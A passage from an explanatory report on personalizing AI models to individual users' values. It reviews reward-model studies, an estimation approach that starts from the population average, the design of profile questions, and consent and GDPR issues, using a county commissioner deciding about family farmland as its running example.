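The last row is the self-consistency ceiling, which is generous because people gave the ratings and rankings in the same round, not weeks apart. Unlike real people, the simulated users were biased toward the first model on the list. After their own conversations, they ranked it best 44.9% of the time and ranked the last model best only 7.2% of the time. GPT-4o is now an old model, and better simulators may come closer to the ceiling.

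### Removing the individual part

Another way to measure what individual fitting adds is to fit a personalized reward model, delete everything specific to the user and see how much accuracy falls. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* makes this possible with its split of each user's weights into a shared average, w̄, and a personal deviation, δ:

w = w̄ + δ

For example, if w̄ is (0.4, 0.3) and the commissioner's weights are (0.6, 0.2), then δ is (0.2, −0.1). The computer estimates w̄ and δ together, with a penalty that keeps δ small unless the user's choices are good evidence for a larger value.

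The main test used Community Alignment, a dataset from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). It contains comparisons of AI answers by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 comparisons per person. Participants were told to follow their own opinion instead of a set of grading rules. The test covered 200 people who had at least 50 usable comparisons in English, and their median was 225.

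The full model correctly predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the general-purpose reward model that supplied its features. Setting every δ to zero changed accuracy by 0.07 ± 0.19 percentage points, so the improvement came from preferences that users share. Removing the penalty on δ did not help, and fitting δ gave no benefit even among the 37 users with at least 250 comparisons. The ± includes variation between training runs but not between samples of users.

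The result was similar on PRISM, with 1,029 users. The shared part alone raised accuracy from 59.0% to 63.3%, but a person's own fitted weights predicted their choices no better than those of another person chosen at random.

The researchers then tried the method on 60 new Community Alignment users, keeping the shared part fixed and fitting only δ.

| Comparisons from each new user | Shared part only | With fitted δ | Difference in points |
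|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

With only a few comparisons, δ mostly fits noise. An assistant would have done at least as well by treating each new user as average.

The researchers checked whether their method could recover preferences they had planted, because a method that could not detect individual preferences would also find nothing. They altered the features of PRISM's answers so that two groups of users had opposite tastes in one respect. With 15 comparisons per user, held-out accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. In a separate test with 60 invented users, individual weights were right 91% of the time, compared with 52% for one set of weights shared by everyone.

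These checks make it unlikely that the real users differ strongly in ways the features capture, but they do not rule out weaker differences or differences the features miss. The researchers built the test preferences from these features, so the checks cannot show whether the features capture what real people disagree about. The features also came from a reward model that scores a response the same for every user. Barreto and colleagues had already found that features learned from pooled preferences may not capture individual differences.

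Some individuality is also invisible to any test that uses pairs of answers. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, modeled how each PRISM participant used the rating scale:

rating = αr + β + random error

Here r is a pooled model's reward for the answer. Someone with a small α gives similar ratings to good and bad answers, and someone with a large β rates everything generously. Fitting α and β to each person, while pulling uncertain estimates toward the average, reduced the typical error from 25.5 to 23.3 points on a 100-point scale. Most of the gain came from β. But if α is positive, the answer with the higher r always gets the higher predicted rating, so the fitting doesn't change which answer in a pair is predicted to win. The adjustment could help an assistant interpret a rating of 60 from the commissioner, but it wouldn't help the assistant choose between two answers about the farm.

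### The correction to LoRe's results

*Reward Basis Decomposition* also casts doubt on LoRe's ten-point gain on PRISM, the largest reported improvement for real users. In Bose and colleagues' released code, the preferred answer was plain text, but the rejected one was a list with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore recognize the rejected answer from its punctuation, even in the test data. Giving both answers the same format lowered accuracy from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the general-purpose reward model.

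Bose and colleagues indicated in private correspondence that the bug affected their published results. The 98% matches none of the LoRe figures given earlier, so it is unclear how much each would change, but the gain on PRISM is no longer good evidence for individual fitting. With the corrected data, LoRe got 99.5% of its training pairs right on Community Alignment but only 61% of held-out pairs, which suggests it had mostly memorized the training data.

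### A benchmark that withholds the profile

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which of two answers better meets one person's needs. It uses 2,830 questions about the arts, lifestyle and society, each with a list of points the asker wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the points and one that avoided them. The reward model had to pick the answer that covered them.

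Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions. PAL, the model that places users among prototype ideal points, scored between 48.8% and 51.5%, about the same as guessing.

These scores are weak evidence of how well reward models use information about a person, because the main comparison withheld the user profiles from the standard models. Without a profile, a model can only choose the answer that would suit most people. When Ma and colleagues gave Gemini the asker's list of points, its accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%. The scores without profiles therefore mostly reflect how much the askers' wishes overlap with general quality. Human raters also found the rejected answers somewhat less helpful, scoring them 4.3 to 4.6 out of 5, compared with about 4.9 for the preferred answers. Gemini may also have had an advantage because it wrote both answers.

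PAL's score is even harder to interpret. The benchmark has only one question per user, so PAL had no earlier comparisons to learn from. Ma and colleagues replaced its usual fitting step with a network that estimates a user's weights from text about them. When they supplied that text, PAL scored between 52.0% and 57.3%.

Profiles helped the personalized models in 12 of 15 tests with the larger of two base models, but in only 5 of 15 with the smaller one. Standard reward models did worse with a user's raw history than with no history. When another model first turned the history into a list of the user's likely wishes, the reward models made up the loss and often did better than with no history.

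### When other people are the judges

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people compare personalized answers with generic ones. A language model inferred facts about users from their real chatbot conversations, and raters picked out the facts relevant to a new prompt. Five language models then used those facts to write personalized answers. Three raters judged 54.6% of these to be no better than the generic answers. Reward models trained on these ratings predicted them poorly, with a correlation of about 0.3.

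The raters were not the users, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If their disagreements were independent noise, a perfect predictor of the raters' shared judgment would correlate with a single rater's scores at about 0.57 (the square root of 0.325). Disagreement among raters therefore explains part of the low correlation, but probably not all.

Zhang and colleagues also found that language models use too many personal facts. People considered about 20% of the facts relevant to a given prompt, while the models selected 40–60%. An assistant that does this might mention the commissioner's duck hunting when answering a question about capital gains tax.

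Evidence on whether outsiders can judge personalization is mixed. Li and colleagues found that a language model agreed with the majority view of nine graduate-student raters in 90% of cases. But the students judged how well answers suited a written profile, which is easier than knowing what a real person would want. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) reports 94% agreement between human raters on ordinary prompts but 40% on personalized ones, although the sample was very small. The PRISM-X results are more convincing because participants judged the answers for themselves.

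### Where personalization does help

The benefit of fitting the individual depends heavily on how much users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. In the table, a pair of answers is highly disputed if at least 30% of users disagree with the majority about it.

| Data | Users | Highly disputed pairs | Users' agreement with the majority | Benefit of personalization |
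|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 simulated | 98% | 51–59% | Largest |
| PersonalLLM | 8 simulated | 16% | 33–93% | Clear |
| Reddit summaries | 5 real | 27% | 81–87% | Small |

Dong and colleagues describe the room for personalization as the gap between a pooled model's accuracy and the limit set by users' own consistency. Suppose one of the Reddit workers sides with the majority 85% of the time and picks their own favored summary 90% of the time. A perfect pooled model would predict 85% of that worker's choices and a perfect profile would predict 90%, so personalization could add at most five percentage points.

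Some people may also benefit much more from personalization than the average user. One simulated user in PersonalLLM agreed with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model worked badly for this user, while a model trained only on the user's own choices did well. If the commissioner's tastes are equally unusual, a small average gain is a poor guide to how much personalization could help them.

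Fitting individuals can also lower performance on safety and reasoning tests. The drop was as large as 20% on the two simulated datasets, but performance hardly changed on the Reddit data, where there was little to personalize.

### Why the gains are small

One possible explanation is too little data. Suppose the commissioner chooses the more traditional of two answers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the average person. With n comparisons, the standard error of the commissioner's rate is about 0.5/√n. PRISM has about 41 comparisons per user, so the standard error is 8 points and a ten-point difference would be hard to detect. With 225 comparisons, the standard error is 3 points and the difference would be clear. But if tradition matters in only one comparison in ten, only about 22 of those 225 are useful, and the standard error rises to 11 points. More comparisons about everyday subjects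 might therefore add little.

Weak features probably contribute too. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, repeatedly trained reward models on PRISM and Community Alignment, leaving out different users each time. On PRISM, the models' performance depended most on which language model had written each answer. On new pairs of answers, the reward models relied too much on simple cues, such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. Features that mostly track such cues would not help a model learn that someone cares about family land.

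There is good evidence that people share many of their preferences about AI answers. *Reward Basis Decomposition* split 941 Community Alignment users into two halves and fitted shared weights to each. Weights from one half predicted 67.0% of the other half's choices, almost as many as that half's own weights did (67.2%). The remaining third could reflect noise or individual taste.

Unstable answers probably don't explain that whole third. In PRISM-X, people's ratings and rankings agreed on about 79% of pairs of models. If someone picks their favored option with the same probability p each time, then p² + (1 − p)² = 0.79, so p is about 0.88 and a perfect profile could be right at most about 88% of the time. Choices between single answers may be noisier, but people would have to contradict themselves on 44% of pairs to lower that limit to 67%. Participants' broader wishes also seemed stable.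 After two years, 92% agreed that their original statement about how an AI should behave still reflected their preferences, although agreeing with an old statement is easier than writing the same one again.

The evidence fits best with the explanation that users share many preferences and that the comparisons rarely depend on personal values. In PRISM-X, the trait that most strongly predicted high ratings was specificity, meaning concrete advice instead of platitudes, which most people probably want. However, the advantage of preference training was not significantly larger in conversations about values or controversial subjects than in others, which counts against this explanation. But the study may have been too small to detect a change in a 1.5-point advantage, and many of those conversations may not have required a choice like the commissioner's. Two equally specific answers could give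 the commissioner opposite advice about the farm, and which one is better would depend on how much the commissioner cares about keeping it in the family.

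## What follows for building a personalized assistant

Fitting a model to individuals has added little on average, so an assistant should start from what most people want and depart from it only as far as the evidence about the user justifies. A simple calculation shows how far that is.

### Start from the average

Suppose people's true scores on concern for nature vary around an average of 0 with a variance of 1. Each choice gives a reading of the person's score, with a noise variance of 9. The average of n choices then has a noise variance of 9/n, and the best estimate gives it a weight of

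1 / (1 + 9/n) = n / (n + 9)

The population average gets the rest of the weight. For a commissioner whose choices average 0.8, the estimates are:

| Choices | Weight on the commissioner's choices | Estimate | Remaining standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.87 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.71 |
| 27 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 81 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.32 |

With three choices, an assistant that used each user's raw average as its estimate would have an expected squared error of 3. Assuming everyone is average would reduce the error to 1, and the weighted estimate would reduce it to 0.75. This is why fitting weights to a new user's first few comparisons can make predictions worse.

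The noise ratio of 9 is only an example. A developer can estimate the real ratio from the correlation between two choices by the same person. A ratio of 9 corresponds to a correlation of 1/(1 + 9), or 0.1. If the correlation were 0.25 instead, the ratio would be 3, and three choices would get a weight of 0.5.

Only choices that involve a value count toward its n, so the assistant needs a separate weight for each value. If none of the commissioner's votes involved keeping land in the family, n is 0 for that value and the estimate stays at the population average.

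The personalized model in PRISM-X had such a fallback. Kirk and colleagues trained the model on each comparison twice, once with inputs specific to the user and once with inputs for a generic user. A user with no history gets the generic inputs.

### Keep different kinds of acts apart

The formula assumes that errors cancel out over many choices, but the effect of a consistent pressure, such as the wish to please the board's chair, does not. Suppose this pressure affects all of a commissioner's votes equally and varies among commissioners as much as their values do. The correct weight is then 1/(1 + 1 + 9/n), which is 0.43 after 27 votes and never exceeds 0.5. An assistant that used the simpler formula would become more confident with each vote, in an estimate that reflected pressure as much as values.

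A better design gives each kind of act its own noise, bias and direction. A like usually signals approval, while a reply often signals an objection, as the study of X users found. A vote on the board can reflect pressures that a private choice does not. To learn how much each kind of act reveals about a person's values, a developer needs some users who have also answered direct questions about them.

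People also don't always give the most attention to the model they prefer. In PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues recorded which of four models people wrote to first and how much they wrote to each. These signals matched the favorite from people's explicit judgments only about 30–39% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice. Ratings and hypothetical payments agreed with each other 72% of the time. An assistant that treated a long conversation as a sign of satisfaction would often be wrong.

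### Ask about what the record leaves out

If nothing in the record bears on a value, the assistant should treat the person's score on it as unknown, not low. Language models can confuse the two. Yun, Su and Wang (2026), in *AI and My Values*, had 20 people chat with a friendly chatbot for about a month, then had a language model infer each person's answers to the Portrait Values Questionnaire from the chats. The inferred profiles matched people's own answers moderately well but tended to overestimate self-direction and underestimate tradition. One participant noticed that the model ranked subjects that had never come up in their chats below technology and math.

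The same mistake could seriously mislead the commissioner. If the assistant took silence about family land for indifference, it would probably lean toward selling.

One direct question can provide as much information as many votes. If an answer has a noise variance of 1 and a vote has a noise variance of 9, one answer gets a weight of 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5, the same as nine votes. Direct answers have their own consistent errors, such as flattering self-descriptions, so ten similar questions would not be worth ninety votes.

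The most useful questions are those whose answers could change the advice. Suppose the assistant would recommend selling unless the commissioner's score on tradition is above 0.5. If the estimated score is 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the recommendation has a 31% chance of being wrong, so the assistant should ask about tradition. If the standard deviation were 0.2, the chance would be under 1%, and the question would waste the commissioner's time. A question about a trade-off is better than one about importance, because people can call everything important. For example, the assistant might ask whether the commissioner would accept 10% less for the land from a buyer who would keep farming it.

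People also seem to prefer being asked about their preferences to having them inferred. At the end of PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate six ways of personalizing an assistant on usefulness, comfort and user control. On a combined scale from 0 to 100, methods based on what people deliberately tell the system averaged 74.2, and methods that infer preferences averaged 52.5. Participants found stated preferences and ratings of answers the most acceptable, and psychological characteristics and physiological responses the least. Chat history fell in between, because people found it useful but thought it gave them less control.

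These participants had twice volunteered for studies that involved rating AI answers, so they may be unusually willing to state their preferences. Still, the gap is large, and inferring a profile from votes and posts would fall among the less popular methods.

### Use only the values that bear on the question

Even an accurate profile can make an answer worse if the assistant uses all of it. Poole and Jahanbakhsh compared using a full profile with using their method, described earlier, of picking out the two values that matter most for a question. They selected 152 very different questionnaire profiles from a survey of 959 Americans. A language model wrote 1,501 scenarios in which someone asks for advice and two values conflict, and Llama 3.1 8B answered a held-out set of them for each profile.

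GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed each relevant value, and the researchers correlated these ratings with the user's priorities. GPT-4o rated from 1 to 5 how well each answer's reasoning supported its recommendation.

| What the model had | Rank correlation with the user's profile | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| No personal information | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Demographics | 0.13 | 3.95 |
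| Full value profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Only the relevant values | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| Relevant values and fine-tuning | 0.52 | 3.41 |

Demographics added nothing. Giving the model only the relevant values worked better than giving it all 19 and harmed its reasoning less. The researchers built the fine-tuned version by training a small add-on for each value, using pairs of answers in which only one expressed that value strongly. The fine-tuned version followed the profile most closely but had the weakest reasoning. Human raters saw a smaller decline in reasoning, from 4.10 with no personal information to 3.88 with fine-tuning.

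These results show that developers can steer a model toward a value profile, but not that people would find the resulting advice better. The instructions name the user's top values, and the score measures whether the answer expresses them. Users did not judge the answers written for their own profiles. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that such judgments would mix value alignment with other qualities of an answer. Leaving them out is a reasonable way to isolate value expression.

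The change may also be hard to notice. In a separate check, 51 people rated from 1 to 6 how strongly answers expressed particular values. Naming the relevant values raised the average rating for the targeted values only from 4.44 to 4.62.

Answers were hardest to fit to people who prioritized self-enhancement values such as achievement, status and wealth. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that training that favors caution and concern for others makes models less likely to follow these priorities. If the commissioner mainly wants the best price for the farm, the assistant might keep bringing up the wetland. A developer should test whether personalization works for people with unfashionable priorities, since an average over all users could hide a failure.

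Many questions need no value profile. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, only 25% of requests for personal advice involved a conflict between values. The system does not adjust an answer when a question involves no values, so the commissioner's attachment to tradition would not affect an explanation of how to file a deed.

### Let the person inspect the profile

People can catch errors in a profile that a test on held-out choices would miss. Shang, Cutrell and colleagues (2026), in *Mimetic Alignment with ASPECT*, studied this with profiles of communication style, which differs from values but raises similar problems. A language model read 90 days of meeting transcripts and messages from each of 20 employees at one organization, then rated each person from 1 to 5 on 92 statements, such as "I like to talk a lot." The employees had already rated themselves.

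The model's ratings matched people's self-ratings exactly 23.8% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from random guessing. The average error was 1.39 points. If people had used the five options equally often, always answering 3 would have given an average error of 1.2. The model was somewhat better at ranking people on some traits, with correlations with self-ratings ranging from −0.03 to 0.48 across the six broad dimensions.

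The employees then saw the ratings side by side, with quotations and the model's reasons. In 411 reviews of particular traits, they

- agreed with the model 141 times,
- kept their own rating against the model's 142 times,
- settled on a compromise 42 times,
- adopted the model's rating 31 times, and
- reached no clear decision 55 times.

They revised their self-ratings in about 18% of reviews. For example, some had forgotten how often they made colleagues laugh until they saw the quotations.

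The reviews also revealed consistent mistakes. The model took sarcasm literally and treated the demands of a job as personality. One participant pointed out that any colleague in the same meetings would have looked dominant too. A commissioner who chairs a committee could make the same complaint. When the model found no evidence of a trait, it gave a low score by default. This was often right for anger, because anger is rare at work, but it would be a bad rule for a value that never came up.

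A person may accept an assistant's correction even if it is wrong. *AI Phenomenology for Understanding Human-AI Experiences Across Eras* (2026), which also draws on the month-long chatbot study, reports that five of the 20 participants preferred the AI's chart of their values to the one based on their own answers. One realized she had misread some of the questions. Others may have found the AI's explanations convincing, and Yun and colleagues warn against treating people's approval as proof that a profile is right. An assistant can reduce this risk by asking for the person's own view first and showing how much evidence its estimate rests on, even when there is little.

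The person should also be able to turn personalization off. Shang and colleagues had each employee rank three replies to ten workplace situations. Replies based on the inferred profile ranked first 42.5% of the time, compared with 32.5% for generic replies and 25% for replies based on self-ratings. The advantage over generic replies was not statistically significant in the rankings but was in a separate set of ratings. The profile-based replies also drew on excerpts from the person's messages, so the profile itself may not explain the advantage. Some people clearly preferred the generic replies. One described the tailored replies as "the wrong personal" and found poorly fitted replies more uncomfortable than generic ones.

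### Consent, persuasion and the law

The commissioner's votes are public, but the commissioner has never published a profile of their values. Combining many small facts can reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Poole and Jahanbakhsh argue that a company needs informed, revocable consent whether it infers a profile or collects it with a questionnaire. In the chatbot study by Yun and colleagues, 18 of the 20 participants found the map of their conversations accurate, and 17 worried about companies using the technology to build value profiles.

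One worry is that a profile can be used to persuade a person as well as advise them. A developer who knew about the grandfather and the drained field could present an offer as a way to honor the family. Evidence on how well this works is mixed. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Sandra Matz and colleagues in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more influential. It also describes a 2025 study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues in which personalizing political arguments had only a small effect compared with changes such as using a larger model.

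In their own trial, 992 people discussed their relationships with an AI model daily for five days. After the first session, people with a personalized model were less inclined to follow its advice than people with an ordinary one. Personalization did not make people feel closer to the model or accept impossible suggestions from it more often. But the models were meant to help, so the trial does not show what a seller could do with the same information. Poole and Jahanbakhsh recommend telling people when an answer has been tailored to their values.

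EU law probably protects political views that a company infers from public acts. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits processing personal data "revealing" political opinions unless an exception applies. In 2022, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on a Lithuanian law that put officials' declarations of interests online (case C-184/20). The declarations named spouses and partners, from which a reader could deduce someone's sexual orientation. The court held that data are sensitive even if they reveal such information only indirectly.

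The law firm Wiggin describes the result in terms of sexual orientation, while Matheson's *CJEU Expands Scope of "Special Category Data"* applies it to political views too. The court's reasoning supports the broader reading. The court found that the word "revealing," which Article 9 uses for political opinions, naturally covers deduction and cross-referencing. The harder question was whether "concerning," the word used for sexual orientation, also covers them.

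The exceptions include explicit consent and data that the person has "manifestly made public." A vote in an open meeting may qualify as public, but it is less clear that a profile deduced from two hundred such votes does. Attachment to family land might not count as a political opinion or a philosophical belief, in which case only the GDPR's ordinary rules would apply.

These rules may change. White (2026), in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, reports that in October 2026 the member states agreed to seek amendments allowing the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with safeguards, and to keep the current definition of personal data. The European Parliament had not yet settled its position. In mid-November, the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned on its page *Digitaler Omnibus*. The GDPR would benefit a U.S. county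 commissioner only if it applied to the company, for example because the company processed the data through an EU office.
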